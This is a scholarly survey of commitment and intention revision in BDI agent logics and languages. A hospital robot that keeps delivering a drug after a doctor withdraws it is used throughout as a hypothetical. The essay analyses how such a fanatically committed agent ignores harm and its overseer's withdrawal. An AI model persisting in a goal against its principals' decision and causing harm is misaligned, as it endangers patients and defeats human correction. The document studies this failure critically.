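Let p be "the drug reaches Room 12 by noon", and suppose the hospital robot has p as a persistent goal. In case (a), a nurse has already brought the drug, so the robot believes p and drops the goal. In case (b), every route is impassable. If the robot believes the routes will stay impassable until noon, it believes p will never be true and drops the goal. If it believes someone may clear a corridor by half past eleven, it keeps the goal and waits.

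In case (c), the patient has gone home, but the drug can still reach the room, so the robot delivers it to an empty bed. In case (d), a doctor has withdrawn the prescription because the drug would harm the patient. The robot believes neither that the drug has arrived nor that it never will, so it carries on. The withdrawal would stop the robot only if it also led the robot to believe that delivery was impossible, for example because the pharmacy had locked the drug away in response.

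A fanatical agent in this sense still updates its beliefs, changes its route when a lift fails, and drops the goal at once in cases (a) and (b). However, it revises its goals on only two grounds, and harm to someone is not one of them. The robot in case (d) may know exactly what the drug will do to the patient and still keep its goal.

Giving the robot a second goal, that the patient stays unharmed, would not reliably prevent the harm. A persistent goal must be something the agent believes is false now. The patient is unharmed now, so her continued safety is a goal of maintenance, and the BEFORE clause does not stop the robot from dropping it. Once the robot believes that delivering the drug means harming her, it has no belief world in which it achieves both goals, and it must give one up. It cannot give up the delivery, which is neither achieved nor impossible, so it gives up her safety.

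The fanatical agent can sometimes avoid wasted effort on its own. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in a paper also titled *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, use the same definition of a persistent goal. Creel's thesis sets out Cohen and Levesque's theorem about futile intentions: if an agent believes that somebody else is going to achieve p, and that p can be achieved only once, it does not intend to achieve p itself. Suppose the robot believes that a nurse on her way to Room 12 will deliver the drug, and that only one of them can deliver it. The robot must then believe that it will never make the delivery itself, so it stops because it believes its intention is impossible to fulfil.

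### Commitment relative to a reason

Cohen and Levesque evidently did not think that every intention should be fanatical. Singh (1991) describes the two grounds for stopping as their attempt to prevent over-commitment. Cohen and Levesque also write that agents can adopt intentions "relative to a background of relevant beliefs and other intentions or goals". Rao and Georgeff therefore distinguish two agents in this formalism, one fanatically committed to her intentions and one with a "relativized commitment".

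An agent with a relativised commitment has a goal p and a background condition q, which is typically its reason for wanting p. It can drop p if it believes p achieved or impossible, or if q fails. The condition on q adds a third alternative inside the BEFORE clause of the persistent-goal formula. A designer could write it as (BEL x ¬q), which requires the agent to believe that q is false, or as ¬(BEL x q), which only requires it to stop believing q. If a garbled message leaves the robot unsure whether a doctor has withdrawn the prescription, the robot must continue under the first version but can stop under the second.

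Let q be "the prescription stands". The table shows what each kind of commitment does in the four cases.

| News | Persistent goal | Goal relative to "the prescription stands" |
|---|---|---|
| (a) The drug has arrived. | The robot must stop. | The robot must stop. |
| (b) Every route is impassable until noon. | The robot must stop. | The robot must stop. |
| (c) The patient has gone home. | It carries on. | It carries on unless it believes that the prescription lapsed when she left. |
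| (d) The doctor has withdrawn the prescription. | It carries on. | It may stop. |

The robot "may" stop in case (d) because the formula permits this but does not require it. Once the robot believes that the drug has arrived, it cannot choose a world in which the drug is yet to arrive. If it believes only that the prescription is gone, it can still choose a world in which it delivers the drug. To make the robot stop, a designer must add a rule that it drops a goal whenever q fails. The definition of relativised commitment does not contain this rule, though it is easy to add.

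The condition q can itself be an intention. If the robot intends to go to the pharmacy relative to its intention to deliver the drug, it can drop the trip when it drops the delivery. The condition can also be about another agent's intention, and Cohen and Levesque used this to give a preliminary account of commitments between agents. For example, the robot might intend the delivery only as long as it believes that the doctor wants the drug delivered. But the robot's highest goal doesn't depend on a further intention of its own, so the robot is fanatical about that goal unless the designer supplies a condition from elsewhere. If that condition is the doctor's wishes, the robot will keep trying to deliver the drug to an empty room until the doctor learns that the patient has left.

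### Can a designer list every reason to stop?

Once someone has thought of case (c), the designer can easily fix it by making q "the prescription stands and the patient is in Room 12". But the patient might have had the same drug an hour ago on another ward, or have told a nurse about an allergy the doctor does not yet know about, or the label on the bottle might be wrong. Each of these needs another condition, and the robot ignores any that the designer has left out. Reiter's axioms for facts have a similar weakness, but the reasons for giving up a delivery are harder to list than the ways to break a vase, because they include anything that might matter more than the delivery.

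Singh (1991), in *Intentions, Commitments and Rationality*, gives a human example. Joe intends to go to Mars and then realises that he does not want to suffer through the training. He has not yet gone to Mars, and going is still possible. He wanted to go so that he would appear in the history books as a pioneer of interplanetary travel, and that reason still holds. The theory therefore gives Joe no permitted way to give up, although giving up seems sensible. He could have made his intention relative to "the training is bearable", but only if he had thought of the training when he formed it.

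The designer could replace the list with one very general condition by letting q be "there is still good reason to deliver the drug", which is false in cases (c) and (d) and in every case that anyone might add. But the robot cannot directly observe whether q is true. After every message, it would have to weigh the benefits of delivery against the harms and alternatives, which is the work the intention was meant to avoid. A more specific condition would be easier to check but would miss some cases.

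Singh makes a similar objection to the whole approach. He considers weakening the two original grounds so that an agent may also stop when p would come about without any burdensome action, or when p is too burdensome to pursue. He thinks all four grounds are special cases of the maxim that an agent should intend something as long as it is useful to do so, a maxim he calls a tautology. An agent that works out what is best for it in every situation doesn't need intentions.

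This objection seems right about the general maxim but wrong about the persistent goal. A fanatical agent checks two beliefs and ignores the rest, rather than working out what is best. This saves it a lot of thought, but also leads it to deliver harmful drugs. Cohen and Levesque's definition may be too rigid, but it hardly requires constant deliberation.

Singh's alternative is to give each commitment a size. When an agent adopts an intention, it decides how much effort the intention is worth, ideally in proportion to its expected utility. It reconsiders only after putting in well over that amount or running out of easy, low-risk ways to succeed. Someone committed to being at the airport by six would try several taxis, then a rental car, then a friend, but shouldn't hijack a bus. Joe could stop once the training took more effort than Mars was worth to him.

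Such a budget limits the fanatic's persistence without requiring a list of reasons. It works best when a goal has come to require a lot of effort. In case (d), the delivery might take only a short trip down a corridor, which would be over long before the budget ran out. Singh considers measuring commitment by risk as well as by effort, but his model in this paper uses only expected utility, which the agent assesses when it adopts the intention. A harm the robot discovers on the way would not count until the next deliberation.

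### Does persistence lead to success?

The BEFORE clause does not require a goal ever to end. An agent can satisfy it by keeping the goal p forever, without ever achieving p or deciding that p is impossible. Cohen and Levesque exclude this with an assumption called "No infinite persistence", written ◇¬(GOAL x (LATER p)), where ◇ means "eventually". According to Creel, they meant it to capture the ideas that agents do not try forever and do not put things off forever.

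The assumption allows them to prove a theorem that connects the agent's mind to the world. Suppose that an agent has a persistent goal p, that it is always right when it believes p, and that it will not come to believe p impossible before it drops the goal. Then p eventually comes true. The proof is short:

1. By "No infinite persistence", the agent eventually drops the goal.
2. By the BEFORE clause, it must by then have believed that p was true or that p would never be true.
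3. By hypothesis, it did not believe that p would never be true, so it believed that p was true.
4. The agent is always right when it believes p, so p was true.

In a 1992 critique of the theory, which Creel's thesis quotes at length, Singh objects that the proof mentions no action. His example is the goal that Helmut Kohl, then the German chancellor, be on top of Mount Everest. Singh says he can easily have this as a persistent goal, never believe that Kohl will fail to get there, and never be wrong in believing that Kohl is there. Under the theory, it follows that Kohl will reach the summit, even if neither of them tries and Kohl has never heard of the goal.

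A defender could reply that Singh is not free to stipulate all this. If Kohl never climbs Everest, the theory implies that Singh will eventually believe that he never will, so one of the theorem's conditions fails. But nothing in the theory explains why Singh would reach this belief. The assumption just excludes every world in which he doesn't. In this theory, a fanatical agent must likewise stop pursuing its goal eventually, but it stops because it achieves the goal or somehow concludes that it never can, not because it notices that the goal is pointless.

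Singh blames two omissions: the assumption does not really forbid procrastination, and the theory has no principle of "fairness", under which an agent who keeps attempting an action eventually succeeds. Creel replaces "No infinite persistence" with a narrower assumption about intentions and adds another called "No infinite deferral", which Creel and colleagues also add. In the 2007 version, if an agent has a persistent goal p and does not come to believe p is impossible before dropping it, the agent must at some point have a plan that it believes will bring about p immediately. If that belief is correct, p comes true.

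The new assumption improves the theory by requiring the agent to do something. Singh could no longer get Kohl up Everest without at some point believing that he was about to perform an action after which Kohl would be there. But Creel accepts that the logic has no causal links between actions and their results, so an unrelated action, such as a sneeze, could in principle serve as the plan. Like the old assumption, the new one is also a stipulation about minds, and it might not fit everyone. A mathematician, for example, may spend her life on a conjecture without ever finding a plan that she is sure will work or deciding that the conjecture cannot be proved.

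### Repeated actions and several intentions

Singh's other two criticisms concern the definition of intending an action. Cohen and Levesque claimed that an agent who intends to do a and then b also intends to do a. But a persistent goal must be something the agent believes is false now. An agent who has just done a believes that it has, so having just done a cannot be its persistent goal. Someone who has rung an alarm once therefore cannot immediately intend to ring it again.

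Creel and colleagues respond that nobody intends an action for its own sake. They redefine intention to include an expected result, so the agent is committed to having done action a with that result. A lumberjack's second stroke is the same type of action as the first, but he expects it to make a deeper cut. The alarm's second ring warns whoever is within earshot at that moment, and they may not have been there a second earlier. Creel concedes that an agent that merely reacts to its surroundings might want exactly the same result twice in a row, but he argues that designers of such agents have no use for a logic of intention. The answer works, but it requires a new description of the result for each repetition.

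The last criticism concerns an agent who runs a cafeteria. One customer orders coffee and another orders tea, so the agent intends two sequences of actions, each of which starts with picking up a cup. It picks up a cup before deciding which drink to pour, perhaps because it doesn't know which pot is ready. Cohen and Levesque's definition requires the agent to believe, before it starts, that it is about to carry out the whole sequence. It doesn't believe this about either sequence, so under this definition it hasn't fulfilled its intention to serve coffee, even after serving the coffee successfully.

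Creel and colleagues address this by distinguishing weak intentions from strong ones. A weak intention is a commitment to bring something about through one's own actions, with or without a complete plan. A strong intention adds the belief that one is now carrying out a plan that will succeed. The cafeteria agent has two weak intentions when it picks up the cup, and forms a strong one when it reaches for the coffee pot. The distinction also fits Bratman's view that plans should be partial. But in Chisholm's case it has the awkward result that the nephew who accidentally runs over his uncle has fulfilled his weak intention to kill him. Creel accepts this, and points out that the nephew had no strong intention to kill the pedestrian.

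Creel and colleagues call their revised notion "commitment with expectation". The expectation is the agent's belief that its present plan will work, and the agent can revise it freely because the BEFORE clause does not apply to it. The commitment is still a persistent goal with the same two grounds for stopping. A hospital robot built to this definition could carry two deliveries at once and wait until a fork in the corridor to choose between them, but it would still take the withdrawn drug to Room 12.

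## Do weaker commitment strategies avoid the failure?

Cohen and Levesque included the conditions for dropping a goal in their definition of commitment. Rao and Georgeff treated intention as a basic state of mind alongside belief and goal, and put the rules for keeping an intention into separate axioms. A designer can therefore loosen an agent's commitment by swapping axioms, without redefining intention. Under the loosest of their axioms, the hospital robot can leave a harmful drug undelivered only if something else has already removed the delivery from its goals.

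### The three axioms

Each possible world in Rao and Georgeff's logic is a tree with one past and many possible futures. Its branches represent the agent's choices. Something is "inevitable" if it is true on every path from the present moment, and "optional" if it is true on at least one. For example, it might be optional that the robot eventually visits the pharmacy and inevitable that noon eventually comes.

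BEL, GOAL and INTEND stand for what the agent believes, has as a goal and intends, and ◇ again means "eventually". "A U B" means that A stays true until B becomes true, or forever if B never does. Let I be short for INTEND(inevitable ◇φ), the intention that φ comes true sooner or later on every path. The three axioms are then:

- **Blind commitment:** I → inevitable( I U BEL(φ) ). The agent keeps the intention until it believes φ.
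- **Single-minded commitment:** I → inevitable( I U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬BEL(optional ◇φ) ) ). The agent keeps the intention until it believes φ or no longer believes that φ is possible.
- **Open-minded commitment:** I → inevitable( I U ( BEL(φ) ∨ ¬GOAL(optional ◇φ) ) ). The agent keeps the intention until it believes φ or no longer has φ as a goal.

Under two further axioms, an agent can intend only what is among its goals, and it can have as a goal only what it believes it could achieve. The table shows what follows for the robot when φ is "the drug reaches Room 12 by noon".

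| News | Blind | Single-minded | Open-minded |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) The drug has arrived. | It may stop. | It may stop. | It may stop. |
| (b) Every route is impassable until noon. | It carries on, still believing that the drug could arrive. | It must stop. | It must stop. |
| (c) The patient has gone home. | It carries on. | It carries on. | It must stop if the delivery is no longer a goal. Otherwise it carries on. |
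| (d) The doctor has withdrawn the prescription. | It carries on. | It carries on. | As in (c). |

In case (a), the robot "may" stop but doesn't have to, because the "until" formulas require nothing after the robot believes φ. In case (b), the blind robot can intend the delivery only while it believes the delivery is possible, so it has to keep believing this for as long as it is committed. The axioms therefore rule out a blind robot that learns every route is closed, so they can't describe one that knows this and carries on anyway.

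Rao and Georgeff equate Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent with a single-minded agent that is also "competent", meaning that all its beliefs are true. For them, an agent with a relativised commitment is a competent agent that is open-minded about both means and ends. Competence does not affect which beliefs end an intention, so the robot goes to Room 12 in cases (c) and (d) because it is single-minded.

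Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent gives up when it believes it will never succeed, while a single-minded agent gives up as soon as it stops believing that success is possible. If a garbled message leaves the robot unsure whether any corridor is open, it carries on under Cohen and Levesque's definition and stops under Rao and Georgeff's axiom. The single-minded robot is therefore slightly easier to stop, but only by doubts about whether it can make the delivery.

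Rao and Georgeff's logic also keeps foreseen harm out of an agent's intentions. In their example, a dental patient believes that having a tooth filled always causes pain, but she intends the filling without intending the pain. They count this as an advantage over Cohen and Levesque, whose agent avoids intending the pain only if it later stops believing that the pain will follow. The result is sensible for the dental patient, but it also allows the robot in case (d) to believe that the drug will inevitably harm the patient and intend the delivery without intending the harm. The three axioms refer only to φ, so the harm cannot release the robot from its intention unless the harm first changes the robot's goals.

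### What does commitment guarantee?

Like Cohen and Levesque, Rao and Georgeff assume that no intention lasts forever:

INTEND(φ) → inevitable ◇¬INTEND(φ)

As written, the axiom covers even an intention to maintain a condition, such as keeping a battery charged. Rao and Georgeff suggest restricting it to intended actions if a designer wants to avoid that.

Their first theorem combines this assumption with each commitment axiom. For the blindly committed agent, the proof resembles Cohen and Levesque's. The blind axiom lets the agent keep its intention until it believes φ or forever, and the assumption rules out forever, so the agent is guaranteed to eventually believe φ. Single-minded agents have the same guarantee if they go on believing that φ is possible until they believe φ, and open-minded agents have it if they keep φ as a goal until then. A second theorem adds competence, the assumption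 that the agent's beliefs are always true, in which case φ actually comes about.

Rao and Georgeff admit that these theorems are less useful than one would like. The proofs never use their axiom that an agent performs the basic actions it intends, so the result is "independent of whether or not the agent acts intentionally". They add that the extra conditions for single-minded and open-minded agents must hold in the real world, and that no agent can enforce them.

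The first admission is more serious, because a robot that never left its charging bay would still come to believe it had delivered the drug. Similarly, in Singh's example, Helmut Kohl ends up on top of Everest because an agent has that goal. Suppose a designer programs a robot to keep every intention until it believes it has succeeded, and somebody then bricks up the door of Room 12. The robot can satisfy both axioms only by coming to believe, falsely, that the drug is in the room. The theorem limits which agents the theory describes, so it gives a designer no reason to expect a more stubborn robot to get more done.

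Rao and Georgeff try to restore a role for action in their third theorem, which concerns a single-minded agent that intends exactly one basic action at every moment and never stops believing that φ can still come about by performing one of these actions. They think this is reasonable to expect in a world without surprises. The theorem states that such an agent will eventually believe φ. But it does not require the intended actions to have anything to do with φ. A robot that intended to polish the floor all morning would meet the conditions as long as it kept believing that it could deliver the drug. The conclusion still depends on the assumption that every intention ends.

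The theorem does help with Little Nell. Rao and Georgeff argue that an agent can know the theorem and reason from it. Dudley can believe that he will save Nell if he does only what he intends and keeps his beliefs along the way, and also that he may fail if he has to do something else. He therefore has no reason to conclude that his plan is unnecessary. In this logic, intending to save Nell requires him to believe only that he can save her. Thomason's principle that an agent who intends a goal believes it will come about no longer holds, so Dudley would have to plan the rest of his day around the weaker belief that the rescue will succeed if all goes well.

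### When does an open-minded agent drop its goal?

Only the open-minded robot can respond to the news that a patient has gone home or a doctor has withdrawn a prescription. Its axiom also has an advantage over relativised commitment, which permits an agent to stop when its reason no longer holds but does not require it to. An open-minded agent must stop when it drops the goal, because it can intend only what is among its goals. The designer also doesn't have to attach a separate list of reasons to every intention. If the robot drops the goal of treating a certain patient, it also drops every intention that requires that goal.

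However, the axiom does not specify when the robot drops the goal. Rao and Georgeff require an agent to have goals that are consistent with one another and that the agent believes it can achieve. They leave the rest to the designer and explicitly postpone the question of how an agent modifies its intentions when circumstances change. If a designer makes the robot keep each goal until it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, the robot is open-minded by definition, but it behaves just like a single-minded one and takes the harmful drug to Room 12. A robot designed to discard goals at random would also be open-minded.

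Under open-minded commitment, when the robot should drop an intention therefore depends on when it should drop the goal. This is some progress, since one good rule for dropping goals could apply to many intentions. But the rule still has to cover the same reasons for stopping, including those nobody anticipated.

Rao and Georgeff find one mixed strategy "particularly interesting", in which the agent is open-minded about its ends and single-minded about the means to them. It can change what it is trying to achieve but does not reconsider a chosen means that is still available. If the hospital robot has chosen the east lift, for example, it does not work out whether the west lift would be slightly quicker. This strategy would have kept Bratman and colleagues' repair robot from comparing two picture tubes at length, while still letting it abandon a repair that nobody wanted any more.

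However, a single-minded robot may keep pursuing a means after it has dropped the end. Suppose the robot is on its way to the pharmacy when it drops the goal of delivering the drug. It can still get to the pharmacy, so if it is single-minded about means, it must finish the trip. To prevent this, the designer has to make the robot's commitment to each means depend on its end, as Cohen and Levesque did when they let one intention be relative to another.

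### What agent programming languages do

Programmers of BDI agents usually write a library of plans. Each plan names the event it responds to, the condition under which the agent can use it, and a series of steps, some of which may be subgoals with plans of their own. An intention is a plan that the agent has started to execute. BDI programming languages differ considerably in what ends an intention.

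Sardina and Padgham point out in *Goals in the Context of BDI Plan Failure and Planning* that an agent written in AgentSpeak, one of the most cited agent languages, may drop a whole intention as soon as it cannot take the next step, even if the obstacle is temporary or there is another way to reach the goal. A hospital robot programmed like this might abandon a delivery because a lift was out of order for five minutes. Yet, although it is much less committed than a fanatic, it would still deliver the harmful drug in case (d), because nothing blocks its way.

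GOAL, a language in which the programmer describes the states of the world that the agent should bring about, has the opposite default. A GOAL agent follows a blind commitment strategy, removing a goal only after completely achieving it. The language has commands for dropping goals, so a programmer can write further rules for giving up. Without such rules, the robot would keep the goal in cases (b), (c) and (d).

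Sardina and Padgham designed the language CANPLAN2 to avoid both extremes. In their example, a thirsty agent goes to a shop for a can of soda and finds that the soda has sold out, but the shop has bottled water. An AgentSpeak agent may give up on quenching her thirst. An agent in the earlier language CANPLAN may wait indefinitely for more soda. A CANPLAN2 agent drops the subgoal of buying soda and buys water.

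The programmer writes a goal in the form Goal(φₛ, P, φ_f), where φₛ is the success condition, P is the program for achieving it and φ_f is the failure condition. In each cycle, the agent executes a step of one intention, takes in any new information, and then drops every goal whose success or failure condition it now believes to be true. If the failure condition for the hospital robot's delivery goal includes "the doctor has withdrawn the prescription", the robot drops the goal when it learns of the withdrawal, before taking another step.

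The failure condition, φ_f, can cover more than impossibility. In one of Sardina and Padgham's examples, an idle robot starts to clean a dirty room, and the failure condition is that the robot has work to do. When work arrives, the robot could go on cleaning, but it has something better to do. So a programmer can use φ_f to express most of Thomason's reasons for dropping an intention, if she thinks of them when she writes the goal.

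Sardina and Padgham prove that a CANPLAN2 agent drops a goal of this kind only in certain circumstances:

- The agent believes the success condition.
- The agent believes the failure condition.
- The goal serves a higher goal, and the higher goal has succeeded or failed.
- The goal serves a higher goal and the agent can make no progress on it, but there is another way to pursue the higher goal.
- The goal is part of a higher goal that the agent was planning in advance, and the planner finds no solution.

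They call this "flexible single-minded" commitment and place it between single-minded and open-minded commitment. The flexibility applies only to subgoals. The agent's highest goal isn't a subgoal of any other goal, so the agent keeps it until it believes that one of the two conditions the programmer wrote holds. If the failure condition for the delivery is just "noon has passed", the robot takes the withdrawn drug to Room 12.

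Sardina and Padgham also acknowledge that their agent may stick to a subgoal for too long if it always has a plan it can execute but none of them ever works. For example, a robot might keep pressing a lift button that has come loose from its wiring. The language assumes that when a plan's starting condition is true, there is good reason to expect the plan to succeed.

In *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*, Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2020) propose that every plan should include an explicit goal and the rules for reacting to events while the agent pursues it. They implemented the idea in two existing languages, Jason and ASTRA. Each plan has a "goal condition", a formula that is true when the agent has achieved the goal.

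At the start of every reasoning cycle, the agent checks each of its intentions. An intention is a stack of plans, with the original plan at the bottom and the plans for its subgoals above it. The agent works upwards from the bottom and checks whether its beliefs imply each plan's goal condition. If they do, it removes that plan and everything above it. Working from the bottom saves effort because an agent that believes it has achieved its original goal doesn't need to examine the subgoals.

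This step covers only case (a). The agent does not test whether a goal has become impossible, whether the reason for it is gone, whether pursuing it would do harm, or whether a better goal has come up. The design therefore automates only blind commitment, and the programmer has to supply any other grounds for dropping a goal.

In one of Bordini and colleagues' programs, an agent announces a job to eleven others, collects their bids and hires the winner. The programmer sets the goal condition for collecting bids to "false", so the automatic check never ends the goal. Instead, the program ends it with the command `.done`, either when everyone has answered or after four seconds. A programmer could similarly give the hospital robot's delivery plan a rule that reacts to a withdrawn prescription. But `.done` marks the goal as finished, so the agent moves on to the next step of the larger plan.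 If that step recorded that the patient had received her drug, the record would be false. Jason also has a command that makes the goal fail, which would be safer here.

Putting the reaction rules inside the plan makes it easier to find the intentions that a piece of news affects, because each rule belongs to the goal it serves. The agent still has to compare each change in its beliefs with every intention, but each comparison is only a quick match against the events named in the rules. However, if the programmer wrote no rule for a piece of news, the agent carries on with its goal.

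### Aborting, suspending and measuring progress

An agent that drops a goal may still need to clean up what it has started. If the hospital robot stops halfway down a corridor in case (d), it still has a drug in its drawer, and a nurse may be waiting for it. *Aborting Tasks in BDI Agents* (Thangarajah, Harland and colleagues, 2007) therefore distinguishes dropping a task from aborting it, which includes cleaning up.

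They also separate aborting from failure. An agent fails at a task when it cannot perform it but the task is still needed, so it may reasonably try again. It aborts a task when it no longer needs to perform it, whether or not it could. Case (b) is a failure, and cases (c) and (d) call for an abort. A language that treats every ending as a failure might make the robot look for another route to Room 12 after the prescription has been withdrawn.

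*Aborting, suspending, and resuming goals and plans in BDI agents* (Harland, Morley and colleagues, 2015) extends this work to goals that an agent sets aside temporarily. In its example, a software assistant is helping an employee, Alice, submit a paper to a conference. It has obtained a paper number from her company and asked her manager for permission to publish. When Alice finds that she cannot attend, the assistant has to cancel the request and report that the number is obsolete. It cannot simply undo its past actions, because the manager has already received the request.

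When the agent aborts a goal, it cleans up the plans for the subgoals before the plan they belong to, but when it suspends a goal, it works from the top down. Harland and colleagues compare six existing platforms. All of them can drop a goal, but only three can suspend goals, and only one lets the programmer attach a clean-up procedure to an abort. Their own design offers all three features, but it assumes that the clean-up procedures never fail.

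Neither paper gives a rule for when to abort. Thangarajah and colleagues describe three situations in which an agent should consider it: an outside event has settled the task, a parallel part of the same plan has failed, or the task has become less important than something else. Their formal rules leave out changes in importance. Harland and colleagues set aside the question of why and when an agent should abort or suspend a goal. So a programmer can use their methods to make the hospital robot return the drug to the pharmacy, but only after something else has triggered the abort.

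There is one built-in occasion for reconsidering a goal, which comes after the goal has been suspended. A suspended goal can have a condition for resuming it, and when that condition comes true, the agent must deliberate about whether the goal is still appropriate. If Alice's travel funds have run out in the meantime, the assistant may abort the submission instead of resuming it. A robot that had paused a drug delivery to fetch blood for a surgeon would likewise have to consider whether the patient in Room 12 still needed the drug. This is a sensible time to check, but a robot that was never interrupted would not be prompted to do so.

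Most BDI systems treat a goal as either complete or incomplete. In *Quantifying the Progress of Goals in Intelligent Agents*, Harland, Thangarajah and Yorke-Smith (2022) estimate how complete a goal is from the resources the agent uses and the effects its plans bring about. This estimate gives the agent better information to decide whether to keep or drop a goal. If two goals conflict, the agent might continue with the one closer to completion. If a deadline is near, it can judge whether a short extension would be worthwhile.

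Progress helps an agent judge how much effort remains, but it is a poor guide to whether the goal is worth achieving. In case (d), the robot at the door of Room 12 has almost completed its delivery, so a preference for nearly finished goals would favour carrying on when stopping matters most.

Harland and colleagues' proposal for maintenance goals, which an agent pursues by keeping something true, is more relevant to harm. A Mars rover, for example, should always keep enough charge to return to base. Harland and colleagues think it is rational for the rover to suspend or abort an experiment if it can predict that the experiment will leave it without that charge. This reverses the priority in Cohen and Levesque's theory, where a persistent goal of delivery displaced the goal of keeping the patient unharmed. But Harland and colleagues' method predicts threats to resources such as battery power.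 To protect the patient in the same way, a designer would have to give the robot her safety as a maintenance goal and a model of which drugs endanger her.

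## What else must change when one intention is dropped?

An agent that drops an intention may also have to change other intentions and beliefs that depended on it. Deciding whether to keep the intention is called reconsideration, and making everything that remains fit together afterward is called revision. An agent can be good at one and bad at the other. For example, a robot might promptly cancel a delivery that has become pointless but still make the detour it had planned only for that delivery.

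Suppose the hospital robot intends to take a drug to Room 12 and dressings to Room 9, and has to collect both from the pharmacy. The drug must stay cold, so the robot also intends to fetch a cool box from a storeroom first. Because it expects to be outside Room 12 just before noon, it has planned to collect the laundry from Room 13 at noon. Now the doctor withdraws the prescription, and the robot drops the delivery to Room 12. It should then:

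- drop the errand to fetch the cool box, which only the drug required;
- keep the trip to the pharmacy, which the dressings still require;
- stop believing that the drug will be in Room 12 by noon, and that it will itself be outside that room;
- keep the intention to collect the laundry, but find another way to be at Room 13 on time.

A robot with so few errands could check them all, but one with 40 multi-step deliveries needs a representation in which most of these changes follow automatically.

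### Goals in order of priority

*A Logical Framework for Prioritized Goal Change* (Khan and Lespérance, 2010) describes an early set of successor state axioms for goals, developed by Steven Shapiro, Lespérance and Hector Levesque. Under these axioms, an agent adopts a goal when somebody requests it and keeps the goal until that person cancels the request. Even learning that the goal is impossible doesn't make the agent drop it, so the agent ends up with inconsistent goals. This makes it harder to stop than Cohen and Levesque's fanatical agent, which drops a goal when it learns that the goal is impossible.

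Shapiro and Gerhard Brewka changed this so that the agent drops goals it believes are achieved or impossible, then chooses a consistent set from the rest by priority. But if two goals with the same priority conflict, the theory doesn't specify which one the agent chooses, and the choice may change after any action. The robot could switch from one delivery to another just because it turned a corner. Khan and Lespérance call this unintuitive. It is also a clear case of the frame problem for intentions, because an irrelevant action has ended an intention.

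Their own theory avoids this by giving every goal a different priority. It represents a goal by the set of paths that fulfil it, where a path is a complete future course of events. G(p, n, s) means that path p fulfils the goal at priority level n in situation s, with level 0 the highest. In outline, the successor state axiom is:

G(p, n, do(a, s)) ↔ (a is an ordinary action ∧ Progressed) ∨ (a = adopt(φ, m) ∧ Adopted) ∨ (a = drop(φ) ∧ Dropped)

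"Progressed" keeps the paths on which action a comes next and removes a from the front of each. For example, after the agent does a, the goal of doing a and then b becomes the goal of doing b. "Adopted" inserts the new goal φ at level m and moves the goals at that level and below down one level. "Dropped" clears every level whose goal implies φ and carries the others forward.

The agent works out its intentions from this list after every action. It starts at the top and accepts each goal that is consistent with what it knows and with the goals already accepted. The other goals stay on the list but become inactive. In Khan and Lespérance's example, an agent wants above all to be rich, then to get a PhD, and then to be happy. She knows that a PhD would rule out wealth and happiness, so she pursues those two. When she goes bankrupt, wealth becomes impossible and she pursues the PhD instead.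 She therefore stops pursuing happiness, although she has neither achieved it nor found it impossible.

The theory can also remove a means along with its end. Khan and Lespérance suggest that an agent who adopts a subgoal should store it together with its parent goal, as a single goal to achieve both. The hospital robot would store "fetch the cool box and deliver the drug". When it drops the delivery, the axiom clears every level that implies the delivery, which also removes the goal of fetching the cool box. If the robot has stored the pharmacy trip once with the drug and once with the dressings, the entry with the dressings remains. Both results are correct, provided that the robot recorded every purpose of each errand.

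The agent's intentions are less stable because it drops one whenever a higher-ranked goal that conflicts with it becomes available. It behaves as if Bratman's filter override were permanently on. Khan and Lespérance present this as an idealised agent who always pursues the best available set of goals. They accept that one could accuse it of wasting resources, and leave to future work a strongly committed agent that would reconsider its choices only under specific conditions.

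### Beliefs and intentions as two databases

Yoav Shoham proposed in 2009 that intention revision is a problem of managing databases. A planner decides what to do, one database stores its beliefs, and another stores its intentions. The databases must stay consistent with each other as the planner adds to them. Van Zee and Doder report in *AGM-Style Revision of Beliefs and Intentions from a Database Perspective* (2016) that Shoham developed the ideas further in a calendar application called Timeful, which Google bought in 2015.

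An intention in this approach is a pair (a, t), an action and the time at which the agent will do it. *Intention as Commitment toward Time* shows why the time matters with the example of Bobby, a household robot. One version of Bobby can schedule tasks but cannot reschedule them. It has agreed to buy ingredients at two o'clock and cook dinner at six. At noon somebody tells it to clean the house, which takes three hours. It misses the shopping, so there is no dinner.

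For Shoham, an agent that intends an action should believe that its results will follow. It need not yet believe that the conditions the action needs will be met, as long as it doesn't believe that they won't be. This suits a planner that fills in details later. Bobby, for example, can plan a dinner without knowing whether the guests are coming, but must drop the plan if it learns that they are not.

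The later versions of the theory separate two sorts of belief. Strong beliefs concern what is possible or inevitable whatever the agent does. Weak beliefs are those the agent gets by adding the assumption that it will carry out its intentions. If SB is the set of strong beliefs, I the set of intentions and Cn the operation of drawing all logical consequences, then the weak beliefs are:

WB(SB, I) = Cn( SB ∪ { do(a)ₜ : (a, t) ∈ I } )

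The hospital robot believes only weakly that the drug will be in Room 12 by noon. If the robot removes the delivery from I, this belief no longer follows from the formula, and neither does the belief that the robot will be outside Room 12. The intention to collect the laundry can stay, because the robot doesn't believe that reaching Room 13 is impossible. The planner then has to find a route. The logic doesn't require a search for the beliefs that depended on the delivery, though a real program would still have to recompute them or store what each one depends on.

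The separation also helps with the Little Nell problem, as van Zee, Dastani and colleagues (2015) point out in *Consistency Conditions for Beliefs and Intentions*. Dudley's belief that Nell will be safe is only a weak one, since it assumes he saves her. A designer can therefore stop Dudley from using it as evidence that the rescue is unnecessary.

### An error in the test for coherence

Thomas Icard, Eric Pacuit and Shoham published the first formal version of the two databases in 2010. Van Zee and colleagues found that one of its axioms was false under the paper's own definitions. The axiom was meant to express that if the conditions for an action hold at a certain time, the agent could do the action then. But the symbol for "possibly" carried no date, so the formula could not specify the moment from which the action was possible.

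No extra axiom could repair this. Van Zee and colleagues prove that the logic is not compact, meaning that an infinite set of its formulas can be inconsistent even though every finite subset is consistent. A proof uses only finitely many premises, so no ordinary proof system can derive everything that follows in such a logic. They solved the problem by attaching a time to the operator "possibly".

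Another error affects what an agent would do. Icard and colleagues counted a set of intentions as coherent with the agent's beliefs if, on some possible course of events, the conditions for every intended action held:

◇ ⋀ pre(a)ₜ, for all (a, t) in I

van Zee and Doder give the example of an agent that would like to attend a workshop and then a conference, but has the budget for only one of them. Consider the course of events in which it skips the workshop. It has the money for the workshop beforehand, and since it doesn't spend it, it also has the money for the conference. The conditions for both trips hold on this path, so the test approves a plan to attend both. It checks the budget before each trip without ever subtracting the cost of the other.

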